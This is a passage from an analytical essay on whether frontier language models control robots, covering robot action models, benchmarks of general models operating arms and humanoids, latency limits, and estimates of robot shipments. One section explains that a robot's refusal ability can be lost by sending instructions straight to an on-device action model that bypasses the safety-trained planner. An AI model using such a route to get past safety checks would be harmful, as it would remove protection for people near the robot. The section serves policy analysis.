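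If world-action models become the dominant approach, a rule that covers only models built from language models might miss many future robots, though not all of them, because the two approaches already overlap. AWS's *Cosmos3-Edge, Cosmos3-Nano, and Cosmos3-Super models now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart* (2026) lists a 4-billion-parameter NVIDIA world model for controlling robots. Half of those parameters belong to a reasoning component based on Nemotron, NVIDIA's family of language models.

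### What the robot model keeps

Developers start from a language model because it brings knowledge that no robot recording contains. When Brohan and colleagues asked RT-2 which object would serve as an improvised hammer, it picked a rock. For someone who was tired, it chose an energy drink. It could also place objects on a particular number or symbol, although the robot recordings contained no such task. Figure reports that Helix, when asked for "the desert item", picked up a toy cactus.

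Physical skill doesn't carry over in this way. RT-2 used movements from its recordings for new purposes, but it didn't learn any movements that weren't in them. Even a model trained on every book about knitting still needs demonstrations to learn the movements.

Training on movements can also make a model lose some of what it learned earlier. To limit this, Brohan and colleagues mixed the robot recordings with the original pictures and text from the web, and found that the resulting model handled unfamiliar situations better than one trained on robot data alone. Xiaomi does the same, using one part pictures and text to nine parts gripper recordings. NVIDIA leaves the parameters of GR00T N1's language component unchanged while it trains the rest.

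None of these measures is aimed at refusals. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests in words. When RT-2 receives a robot task, the software allows it to choose only action tokens, so it can't write a refusal. It could still end the task or keep the arm from moving, and a developer could record demonstrations that teach it to do so. But ordinary demonstrations show people carrying out the instructions, so they contain no examples of refusal for the model to imitate.

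GR00T N1's action network takes its information from the twelfth layer of the language model rather than the last, because NVIDIA found this both faster and more successful. GR00T N1 doesn't use the later layers, which would have turned that information into an answer. The language model may well still represent a request as harmful somewhere in its first twelve layers, but nothing in the training connects such a representation with keeping the arm still.

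Google DeepMind seems to accept this division of labour. Its model card for the smaller VLA, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists as an advantage that the model can't produce harmful text, because it outputs only movements. For semantic safety, which means choosing actions that are harmless in context, the card recommends connecting the VLA to an embodied reasoning model such as ER 2. Google DeepMind reports that ER 2 complies with the safety policies for Gemini models about as well as its parent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. 凤凰网 notes that when the company published a test of resistance to disguised harmful orders together with Gemini Robotics 2.5, the headline score was for Gemini 4 Argon, a general model, rather than the new VLA.

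A robot with both models can therefore refuse instructions as long as they pass through the upper model. If a customer sends instructions straight to the on-device VLA, perhaps because the warehouse has poor reception, the robot keeps its knowledge of objects but loses the upper model's ability to refuse.

### Is a VLA frontier AI?

Judged by size, the language model in a robot controller is not a frontier model. Adamopoulos and colleagues put typical VLAs at 1 to 5 billion parameters and large language models at hundreds of billions. The largest version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 has 10.5 billion. Amazon's language model Ergo has 1.1 trillion, of which 55 billion are active for any one token, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). FAR-1 is large for a robot model but has less than 6% as many parameters as Ergo. Ergo itself is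 somewhat behind the frontier. Amazon (2026) reports that it scored 65.4 on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3.

But a model's size is a poor predictor of how well it controls a robot. OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, beat a 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 by 16.5 percentage points across 29 tasks. Xiaomi found that extra data reduced its model's errors more than extra parameters did. VLA developers have little reason at the moment to build models at frontier size, and they have a reason to keep them smaller because robots must react quickly. A policy of withholding top models would therefore have little effect on these developers.

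People who worry about frontier models have in mind systems that can make long plans and deceive their supervisors. A network that outputs the next second of arm movement has little opportunity to do either. It can hurt someone in the way a badly designed machine can, and the usual remedies for dangerous machines apply to it.

Only some VLAs descend from frontier models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a VLA that Google DeepMind made by further training Gemini 2.0, then its main general-purpose model line, on robot actions. This VLA is literally made from a frontier model. But π0 comes from PaliGemma, OpenVLA from the smallest Llama 2 model, and GR00T N1 from a compact vision-language model, none of which was among the most capable models of its time. For VLAs like these, the first premise of the erosion argument is true only if "models made from them" means models made with the same technology.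 For the same reason, a descendants clause that names only frontier models as ancestors covers Gemini Robotics but not π0.

The answer changes again if we consider the whole robot. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* presents the reasoning model and the VLA as parts of "one powerful and versatile system", and the reasoning model is a recent general model with extra training. Hansen and Xu add in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the reasoning model can delegate movement to any VLA. A VLA should also work with any model that can write a sentence, because it takes instructions in ordinary language. A company could therefore put a frontier model in charge of a robot that already runs on a VLA without retraining the VLA.

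## General-purpose models operating robots directly

Training a VLA requires recordings of people doing the work. Some researchers now skip this step and connect a general-purpose model to the robot, much as others connect one to a web browser. They don't change its parameters, so the same model can answer emails and stack blocks. Deciding whether such a controller is a frontier model therefore doesn't require finding out which model it was derived from.

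### From camera image to movement

*Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent2Act, a program that connects models to simulated robots. Agent2Act sends the model an order, such as to put a red block in a box, along with the current camera images, the measured positions of the arm and gripper, and a short history of earlier attempts. The model can also request distance measurements. It replies with its next objective, one or more target positions for the gripper, an instruction to open or close it, and a description of what the cameras should show afterwards.

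Agent2Act then checks whether the arm can reach the target. If it can't, the model gets the reason and proposes something else. Otherwise Agent2Act converts the target into robot commands, runs them for a limited time and takes new pictures. The model compares these with its earlier description, then continues, corrects the movement or declares the task complete.

Inverse kinematics, the geometric calculation that converts a hand position into joint angles, needs no trained network. The checks that Huang and colleagues describe test whether a movement is possible, so they would presumably allow a harmful movement that the robot could perform. The model never commands a motor here, so a policy that bars models from commanding motors could fail to cover it, just as it could fail to cover a model that directs a pretrained controller.

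GPT-6 Astra controls a robot arm much better when it is told after each movement how far the arm ended up from its target. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that when testers withheld this feedback, the model's success rate on simple instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average attempt grew from about 32 minutes to 58. Even with the feedback, jobs like picking up a block of the right colour took about half an hour.

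### Models before Astra

In the oldest version of this idea, the language model only did the planning. Williams recounts how Google's SayCan system used a language model in 2022 to break the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as fetching a rag. Other software had to turn each step into movement, which proved harder.

The planning wasn't very good either. In 2025 Butter-Bench, an experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in everyday jobs, measured how useful models were when someone asked a robot vacuum cleaner to pass the butter. The models chose among simple commands such as "go forward" and "rotate", so they needed no dexterity. The best model scored 40%, while people who steered the same robot from a computer averaged 95%. One Claude model, looking for the package that contained the butter, turned the robot back and forth until it was disoriented. Andon Labs thought at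 the time that language models would most likely never be used to generate gripper positions and joint angles, but within a year they were.

In July 2026, Berman and colleagues at Anthropic published the most systematic test from before that change. They tried twelve models from five developers on several robot bodies, mostly simulated, and varied the control interface, the level at which a model connects to the robot.

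| Control interface | What the model outputs | Best results |
|---|---|---|
| Joint forces | A force for each joint at every step | Claude Opus 4.6 kept a four-legged robot balanced but couldn't make it stand up |
| Program code | A Python program that computes the forces | Several programs balanced the four-legged robot for nearly two seconds |
| Training a new controller | A scoring rule, a network and a training schedule | GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview trained the most competent controllers |
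| Hand movements | Seven numbers per step for a robot arm | 5.5% of kitchen tasks completed |
| Commands to a pretrained controller | Walking speed and direction | 54 points out of 100 on eleven navigation tasks |

None of the models got the humanoid, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints, up from the floor, though newer models balanced it better if it was already standing.

The arm tests used 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove, with five attempts at each. Success rates ranged from 0% for several models to 5.5% (11 of 200 attempts) for Claude Mythos Preview. Most failures came late in the attempt. The newer models usually moved the hand towards the right object and often touched it, but then failed to grasp it or lost it on the way.

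Berman and colleagues then added a cursor, a small red cross that the model could move over the gripper camera's picture to identify the object at that point and get its distance. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% (3 of 50 attempts) to 32% (16 of 50). Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects made almost no difference. The model apparently had much of the necessary skill already but lacked precise information about where objects were. This is awkward for anyone who relies on incapacity as a safeguard, because a cursor is easy to write, and a developer who had tested the model without one would have underestimated its success rate fivefold.

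Berman and colleagues also had the models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct, which proposed each movement of the arm for the model to accept, edit or replace. This worked far better than direct control. On the standard 40 tasks, however, MolmoAct did worse under every model's supervision than it did alone. Its performance dropped more with Mythos Preview than with two older Claude models, because Mythos Preview overrode good proposals too often.

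The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete at all. Several models did better on these than the VLA alone, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share. Each model had only 36 attempts, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but it makes sense that a supervisor would help with tasks the VLA can't do alone and mostly interfere with those it can.

In their trials with a real four-legged robot, no model managed a lap of the office corridors. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was to one side of its path when it was straight ahead, and the robot dragged the bin along for a couple of metres with one leg caught. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook a reflection in a glass door for the table it was looking for and sent the robot charging at the door until somebody stopped it. These were failures of perception, with no sign of misalignment, but the robot could have damaged the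 door whatever the cause.

### The speed gap

A robot that balances needs corrections all the time. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling their legged robots in real time takes about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. The models they tested could deliver 0.2 to 0.4 a second without extended reasoning, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. The shortfall is therefore

$$\frac{83}{0.4} \approx 208 \qquad \text{to} \qquad \frac{83}{0.2} = 415,$$

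so the models would have to become roughly 200 to 400 times faster.

A simple calculation shows what such a delay means for a humanoid. Treat it as a stiff pole with all its weight at a height $h$ of 0.7 metres, leaning at a small angle $\theta_0$. If nothing corrects the lean, it grows as

$$\theta(t) \approx \theta_0 \cosh\left(t\sqrt{g/h}\right),$$

where $t$ is the time in seconds and $g$ is 9.8 metres per second squared. A lean of 1 degree becomes about 21 degrees after one second. The first correction arrives after 2.5 seconds at best, and by then the robot is on the floor. This is why Berman and colleagues paused the physics of their legged robots while the models worked out each command. Their results show what a model could do if it were much faster.

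Astra, which came out two months later, did not close the gap. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot company Galbot, describes a 30-second walk that took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, again with the physics paused. That is about 2 hours and 46 minutes of computing, or 332 seconds for each second of walking. The walk needed about eight decisions a second, a tenth of the rate in Anthropic's estimate, but each decision took roughly ten times as long.

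One way around this is to leave balance to a pretrained controller, which needs only an occasional command. The other is to use a robot that is stable without constant control, such as an arm bolted to a bench. The arm doesn't fall over between commands, and the block it is reaching for stays where it is. Berman and colleagues didn't need to pause the simulator for their arm tests, and they already considered a stationary arm controlled by a language model plausible for laboratory automation and light manufacturing.

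### Arms since September 2026

With arms, Astra improved on the earlier results almost at once. It was briefly the top-rated system on RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot control, ahead of specialised models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a successor to π0. Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that in early tests on real arms, Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, a task that allowed an error of a few centimetres. It fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot, which left hardly any room for error, in only 2 of 20.

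*VICTR* (2026) reports the same gap between knowing what to do and doing it, in a small pilot that the developers of a VLA system ran with Astra. Astra had no training on the robot, but it always identified the right objects and moved the arms sensibly towards the goal. Robot-specific models still executed the movements better, and ten demonstrations of the task helped Astra less than they helped the VLA.

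The company XDOF has tracked the change over time with Ember-0, a test on real two-armed robots. Its 16 tasks include tying a knot, picking up bread with tongs and moving a crisp without crushing it. The robots attempt each task 30 times, and people label the grasping errors and collisions. According to ifeng's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2% two months later. Success on the tongs task rose from 10% to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model to spread out a crumpled T-shirt; earlier models had failed in all 143 valid attempts.

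Cloth and rope had seemed especially hard for these models because the material changes shape when pulled and the arms have no sense of touch. The gain on Ember-0 is too broad to be explained by luck on one task. But GPT-6.2 Astra still takes an average of 10.1 seconds per prediction, down from 15, and fails more often than it succeeds.

Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, began in October with AA-Robotics v0.1, a test using real robot arms in its own laboratory. In November it moved to a simulated humanoid with AA-Robotics-Sim, which rewards learning. For each of ten tasks, the model gets five practice attempts in different rooms and may keep only the notes and programs it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes, starting each with those same files. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2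 Sol in 41.

Results varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra played every melody correctly on a toy piano, did every sum on an abacus and fitted every part onto a moving cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models together got only five dishes into the rack, and no model put a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

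### What happens when the world doesn't wait

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by a joint research team centred on the Chinese company SenseTime, shows the sharpest contrast between simulation and reality. In the simulated tests, Astra first studied recordings of successful attempts, the same material that developers use to train specialised models, and wrote a package of notes, sample movements and small programs for its own use. The team then allowed it up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions, it completed more than 95% of the tasks in several well-known benchmarks and 81.9% on RoboDojo, where the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate.

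The extra steps helped because Astra often detected a failed movement and tried something else. Failed movements do no physical damage in a simulator. The standard RoboDojo limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot motion, but Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing while the simulated objects stayed in place.

In tests on eight real robots, the team gave Astra no recordings, normally limited it to an hour and kept a person at the emergency stop. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. It folded cloth in 2 of 4 trials on one of the arms, and failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug, across three robots. With so few attempts, the plug results are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%, assuming the same chance of success each time. Even that rate would be too low for a commercial robot doing electrical work.

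Persistence can also cause problems on a real machine. When the gripper pressed against the table, the arm's safety system shut it down, and Astra couldn't recover. On one robot hand, repeated attempts at a grasp heated a finger to 62 °C and interrupted the work. A dropped part may be out of the robot's reach.

Running Astra also takes considerable time and money. On one set of long simulated tasks that it nearly always completed, an attempt took almost two hours and used about nine million tokens, which would cost about $9 at the team's estimate of a dollar per million. On RoboDojo, with the extra steps allowed, an attempt took more than three hours on average. On the real humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run deliberating.

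The team then built a simulated flat in which time keeps running while the model deliberates. Asked to make breakfast, Astra watched an egg through the robot's camera and correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set. But the burner stayed on while Astra deliberated, and by the time it was off, about 90 seconds after the egg had set, the egg was charred. In another run, Astra left the refrigerator door open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. The team presents only a handful of these episodes, too few to estimate a failure rate, but the cause is fairly clear. Astra acts on a picture that may be many seconds old, whereas a VLA such as π0 gets a new one about every half second. The same delay would be much more dangerous if a child walked into the arm's path.

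A fast VLA under a slow supervisor might solve this problem, and the SenseTime team also tested that combination on RoboDojo. Under the standard conditions, Astra alone succeeded in 15.6% of attempts, and the VLA π0.5 alone in 6.9%. When Astra only set goals and π0.5 carried them out unchecked, the success rate was 5.8%, no better than π0.5 alone. When Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements in groups of four and corrected them, success rose to 25.8%. Adding the notes from demonstrations raised it to 54.2% but used about seven times as many tokens.

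In July, every model made a good VLA worse on the standard tasks. In October, Astra made a VLA better, but that VLA had been failing at more than nine tasks in ten, so the two results don't contradict each other. Both agree with what Anthropic found on its three new tasks. They don't yet show that the combination can be both successful and fast, because it succeeds through Astra's checking, which also slows it down. The more a developer lets the VLA act without review, the more the robot is limited to what the VLA can do alone.

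### General models against specialised ones

Whether general models will replace specialised robot models is now a matter of open dispute. Huang and colleagues compared both kinds on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark on which 1 is a perfect score. The two best specialised models and the two best general ones scored as follows:

| Model | Kind | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness |
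|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Specialised | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Specialised | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Astra | General | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.80 |

In general manipulation tasks, such as opening doors, pouring and scooping, all four general models in the comparison scored below every specialised model. All four also scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to a poor understanding of how to grasp objects. Astra handled a cooking pot better after it was told where to grip.

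These scores come from simulated robots, but they are still informative about real ones. *RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran 22 combinations of robot and task both in the simulator and in reality, and found a correlation of 0.97 between the scores. This shows that the same things are hard in both places, but a score of 0.8 in the simulator won't necessarily be 0.8 on the factory floor. The SenseTime results illustrate this for a different set of benchmarks.

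Later models have changed the order. The evaluation company Playground combines results from many benchmarks into one index. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and Claude Fable 5.2 second, ahead of any dedicated robot model. Both came out in November, after the RoboColiseum comparison. According to ifeng, GPT-6.2 Astra also ranked first for one cheap type of arm on RoboColosseum, a separate benchmark from RoboColiseum. *RoboColosseum* (2026) describes a network of sites with four types of real robot, where five VLAs compete against three general models that the testers access over the internet.

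The top general-purpose model on a leading benchmark with real robots still isn't practical for the hardest tasks. It fully completes one in ten of them, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 worth of tokens, which is more than a robot owner could pay a person to do it.

Playground also suspects that the newest models owe their lead to deliberate training. General models control robots largely by writing code, so their rank in the index should follow their skill at coding, and for most of them it does. GPT-6.2 Astra is 382 points above that trend. In this index 400 points multiply the odds of outscoring a rival by ten, so the excess multiplies them by

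$$10^{382/400} \approx 9.$$

Playground infers that developers now fine-tune their general models for robot use, though it concedes that public results can't yet identify the cause. Better vision might explain some of the excess. If the inference is right, "no robot training" describes the early experiments with Astra better than it does today's leading models, and at least some developers have gone from tolerating robot use to preparing for it.

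The researchers whom Williams interviewed in October disagreed about whether general models will take over robot control. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought that one large model could well handle both the reasoning and the movements. Zeyu Shen of Princeton did not expect Astra to take over everything. He argued that it is too slow, doesn't react to sudden changes, and is far too large to run on a robot, which would still need its own small model in case the internet connection failed. The robot-company founders Wang Qian and Xu Huazhe also doubt that general models will replace specialised ones. Both founders and OpenAI have products that give them a commercial interest in the question.

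Shen's case seems the stronger one for anything that moves quickly or works near people. Speed may improve a great deal, but a more intelligent model in a data centre won't fix a dropped connection. However, the sceptics' case supports actuator withholding less strongly than one might hope. A small model on the robot can keep it upright and finish the current movement while a frontier model, when connected, decides what the robot does next. That arrangement would satisfy Shen's objections and still breach total withholding. Robots would have no use for a frontier model only if specialised models also took over the planning, and general models are furthest ahead in planning and following instructions.

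### The first premise

The first premise of the erosion argument was that frontier models, or models made from them, can operate robots. Frontier models themselves can now operate stationary arms that handle rigid objects at their own pace. The 17 successes in 18 trials are a small sample, but they come from several real robots without demonstrations, and the 19 blocks in the bowl are further evidence.

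The same is true of humanoids if a pretrained controller keeps them on their feet. On the SenseTime team's real G1, Astra moved the arms through the existing motor software and picked up and dropped objects in 2 of 3 trials. It made the robot turn, walk and stop through the manufacturer's interface in 3 of 3 trials. The runs were slow and supervised, and they don't show that a model could direct a humanoid through a busy warehouse.

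The premise is still false for balancing a robot joint by joint in real time. For now, it is also false for inserting a plug or catching a falling cup, but that list may change, since handling a T-shirt was on it until Ember-0 in November.

Before September 2026, frontier models mostly failed at operating robot arms directly, so a company that kept them away from its arms gave up little. The models can now do the job, but slowly and at a price few customers would pay.

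## How many robots run on such models

The second premise of the erosion argument starts with the claim that companies sell, and customers use, robots that run on frontier models or models made from them. This looks obviously true, since companies announce new robots almost every day. The number of such robots is much harder to determine, mostly because press reports treat four different numbers as one.

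### Four numbers

Robot counts can differ widely depending on whether they cover all robots shipped or only those in paid work. By September 24, 2026, the Shanghai company AgiBot had shipped 20,000 humanoids, including machines in laboratories and storerooms. It handed over the 20,000th that day to the owner of Chimelong Spaceship Park, an indoor theme park in the southern Chinese city of Zhuhai. More than 300 AgiBot robots began regular service at the park the same day, according to Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026).

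Neither figure shows how many of the 300 work without teleoperation, or how many run on a model derived from a language model. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) includes a photograph of one of them demonstrating a tea ceremony. The robot might use a VLA to find the cup, or it might replay recorded movements while a pretrained controller keeps it steady. A visitor would have trouble telling which.

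A robot can belong to any of these groups without belonging to the others. For example, a university's robot arm may run on a VLA but do no paid work, and a commercial arm may stack cartons using hand-written software and no language model. The premise is about robots that do paid work and run on such a model, and it's most convincing if nobody operates them remotely.

Market researchers publish shipment figures, and some break them down by use, which gives a rough idea of how many robots do paid work. There seems to be no published total for robots that work without teleoperation, or for robots that run on descendants of language models. Both totals would be hard to compile. A remote operator may take over for one difficult grasp, so the same robot can change category several times in a shift. Owners can also replace a robot's model after delivery. For example, the SenseTime team connected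 GPT-6 Astra to a Unitree G1, so that a frontier model directed a standard commercial humanoid, and shipment statistics don't reflect such changes.

### Humanoids shipped

Even the number of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 is uncertain. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* gives the lowest count, from the firm Smart Analytics Global. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest, from a Chinese industry committee. Three other counts fall in between, from Counterpoint Research (2026), the research firm IDC (in Gasgoo's *IDC*, 2026), and a Chinese industry alliance (in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

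| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 | AgiBot's part |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 worldwide | About 8,400 |
| Counterpoint Research | More than 22,000 worldwide | About 9,700 |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 worldwide | More than 8,600 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | More than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone | No figure |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | More than 40,000 from China alone | No figure |

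The highest count is more than twice the lowest. The three research firms differ by only about 15% on AgiBot, the largest maker, so most of the disagreement probably concerns smaller makers and what counts as a humanoid. Counterpoint, for example, includes Galbot, which sells a two-armed robot on wheels. The two industry bodies may also benefit from reporting a large number.

Counterpoint's figures are consistent with AgiBot's own. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports Counterpoint's estimate that 16,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in 2025, about 31% of them, or roughly 5,000, from AgiBot. Another 9,700 AgiBot robots followed in the first half of 2026 and about 4,600 in the third quarter, for a total of about 19,300. AgiBot says it had made 20,000 by September, and it also built some before 2025. Counterpoint may well get part of its data from AgiBot, which would make this agreement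 weaker evidence.

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, bringing the year's total above 38,000, according to Counterpoint data in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). They had averaged about 11,000 a quarter in the first half. HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index* adds that AgiBot's share fell from 43% to 28.8%. AgiBot therefore shipped slightly fewer robots than its first-half quarterly average, and all the growth came from its competitors. Counterpoint had forecast just over 50,000 for the year, which makers will pass if they ship 12,000 in the fourth quarter, 25% fewer than in the third.

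### Shows, shops and research

In the first half of 2026, more than 60% of the humanoids in Counterpoint's total, over 13,000 robots, went to customers who wanted them for entertainment and performance or for research and data production. About 19% went to service and guidance, which includes shops and unstaffed pharmacies. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing and logistics.

Customers may well be paying for robots that perform. Counterpoint Research reports that AgiBot's small X2 is widely used in China's rental market for performances. But a robot can dance a rehearsed routine using a pretrained controller, without a language model.

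Robots that produce training data raise a different problem, because they are usually teleoperated. A humanoid may fold shirts all day under remote control to record examples for training a VLA, without necessarily running on one itself.

Other sources divide the market differently. TechNode (2026), which gives the same total as Smart Analytics Global, reports that industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments in the first half. This figure and Counterpoint's can both be right if "commercial" includes performances. Research, data production and any other non-commercial uses would then make up less than 30%, so performances would have to exceed 30% to bring Counterpoint's combined group above 60%. In April, IDC (2026) put more than 85% of deployments in performances, education, data collection and guided tours, and described the pilots in manufacturing and logistics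 as early. The 70% figure therefore doesn't show that most of these robots work in factories.

Parks, shops and public venues supplied most of the growth in the third quarter, so paid work is probably becoming more common. Robots in those places talk to customers, and a language model is the obvious way to make them talk. But the model may not control their movements. A robot guide, for example, could use a chatbot only for conversation and take its gestures from a fixed list.

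### Factories

Counterpoint's total and shares imply that companies shipped about 2,900 humanoids for manufacturing in the first half of 2026. AgiBot has put groups of its G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, through partnerships with Longcheer Technology and Joyson Electronics. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics makers, raised its 2026 target for its Walker S series from 2,000–3,000 robots to 5,000. It delivered about 1,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first half, so most of the 5,000 had to come in the second half. UBTECH rose to third place among makers in the third quarter, which suggests that it was catching up.

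A robot shipped to a factory may also spend a long time in tests. Galbot announced a successful test on the production lines of the battery maker CATL in March. HumanoidMegaHub lists pilots at Audi and at a Swiss aircraft manufacturer in the autumn. It also lists a commercial contract for Agility Robotics to put its Digit humanoids in a Kansas farm-machinery factory, but not until 2027.

Google DeepMind called its humanoid trial at Mercedes-Benz a proof of concept. The robot succeeded in 96% of attempts. The trial is the clearest public example of a factory humanoid whose planning model is closely related to a frontier model, but it adds almost nothing to the number of robots in paid work.

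Reports of factory work can also leave the role of teleoperation unclear. In November, the Swiss start-up Embodied AI introduced a wheeled humanoid called AIR, which HumanoidMegaHub describes as teleoperated from day one and 98% reliable in real factory deployments. A 98% success rate with a person at the controls is good evidence about the robot's motors and grippers, but readers would need to know how many of the successes came without an operator to learn anything about its AI.

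Tesla's Optimus is famous, but Tesla has made relatively few and so far sold hardly any. Fortune (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Tesla and its American rival Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped over 5,000. Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of that year's installations, which would be close to 800 robots. Omdia and Counterpoint may treat robots that Tesla keeps for itself differently, since a robot can be installed in its maker's own building without being shipped. In early December 2026, HumanoidMegaHub reported that Optimus would ship in 2027 and that Tesla was converting a former car plant in Fremont, California, to build it.

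Xiaomi has reported one of the largest training efforts for a robot model, but Xiaomi, Tesla and Figure are all outside Counterpoint's five largest makers of humanoids. The fifth, Leju Robotics, shipped 650 humanoids in the first half, so those three companies each shipped at most 650. The five largest makers are all Chinese and account for 86% of total shipments.

The number of factory humanoids that run on VLAs can only be inferred. Counterpoint Research reports that Galbot has developed VLAs for industrial work, and it treats the VLA as the existing design to which makers are now adding world models. At least half of the 2,900 humanoids probably had a VLA available. Counterpoint's totals don't show whether the robots used it or for which part of the job, though the makers know.

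### Warehouses and shops

Warehouses have far more robots than any other place where these models are in use, and Amazon has the largest fleet. Its robot model FAR-1 runs on about 500 production robots, and the company plans to increase this tenfold in 2027. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025. Measured against a fleet of one million, the share is

$$\frac{500}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.05\% \quad \text{now, and} \quad \frac{5{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.5\% \quad \text{after the increase.}$$

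That is one robot in 2,000 now and one in 200 if the plan succeeds. The fleet has presumably grown since it reached a million, so both shares are probably slightly smaller. Amazon's fleet consists largely of mobile robots that carry goods around the building, a job that doesn't require identifying the goods. If FAR-1 runs mostly on robots that handle objects, its share of those must be much higher than 0.05%.

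Amazon also uses a model to help direct the mobile robots. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* describes DeepFleet, which predicts how robots on a warehouse floor will get in each other's way, helps assign their tasks and routes them around congestion. It makes the fleet about 10% more efficient. Many readers associate "foundation model" with chatbots, and mistakenly counting DeepFleet as a language model could raise the total from 500 robots to a million. Amazon presents DeepFleet as applying the method behind language models, training on huge amounts of data, to robot traffic. A descendants clause that names language models would leave it out, but if the clause covered every large trained model, Amazon would have to withdraw a working system from most of its warehouses.

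Conversational robots are also easy to overcount. In June 2026, Amazon showed a new version of Proteus, its mobile warehouse robot, that can respond to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). A worker could presumably ask it to take a cart to another dock. A language model probably interprets the request, but conventional navigation software could still do all the driving. If the language model were a frontier model, total withholding would forbid this arrangement, while motor-command withholding would allow it.

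Deployments also end, and press coverage tends to miss this. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025), published on October 22, 2025, presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinated several robot arms at once, as one of Amazon's newest technologies for its operations. On February 25, 2026, Amazon added a note to the announcement saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in operations, though the underlying technology would continue to support employees. Anyone who counts robots from announcements would still include Blue Jay. If a company can abandon a prominent system after four months, a planned tenfold increase may also fall short, so the 5,000 robots planned for 2027 shouldn't be counted as existing robots.

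GXO, a logistics company, and Apptronik, a maker of humanoids, have a conditional plan for up to 1,000 robots. A count of working robots should include only those that Apptronik has delivered and GXO has put to work. If all 1,000 arrived, they would nearly equal the roughly 1,100 humanoids that all makers together shipped for warehousing and logistics in the first half of 2026, based on Counterpoint's shares.

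The type of model is public for a few robots that work in shops. The Japanese company Telexistence makes robots for convenience stores, and AWS, its partner in developing the next model, reports that the existing robots run on VLAs but doesn't say how many there are. Galbot shipped more than 1,100 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and works with the delivery company Meituan on automated pharmacies. Counterpoint says such shops supply training data as well as selling medicine. A robot there can be in paid work and in training at the same time, which makes it hard to distinguish a pilot from a product.

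### Homes

Households have received very few humanoids. The categories that Counterpoint lists for the first half of 2026 account for more than 97% of shipments, leaving at most 3%, or about 660 robots, for homes and all other uses. That limit would be higher if Counterpoint counts some home robots under service. UBTECH has launched a home brand, UWORLD, but its robots are meant for companionship, education and entertainment rather than housework.

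The best-known household humanoid in the West is 1X's NEO, which opened for orders in October 2025 at $20,000, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. 1X said that its staff could, with the owner's agreement, operate NEO remotely for chores it hadn't yet learned. The number of NEOs delivered would therefore be an upper limit on the number of homes where NEO does the chores by itself. The company Figure also wants to sell to households, but it had at most a few hundred robots in 2025 for all uses, including its own research.

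Homes thus contribute little to the case for the second premise at present.

### Cars

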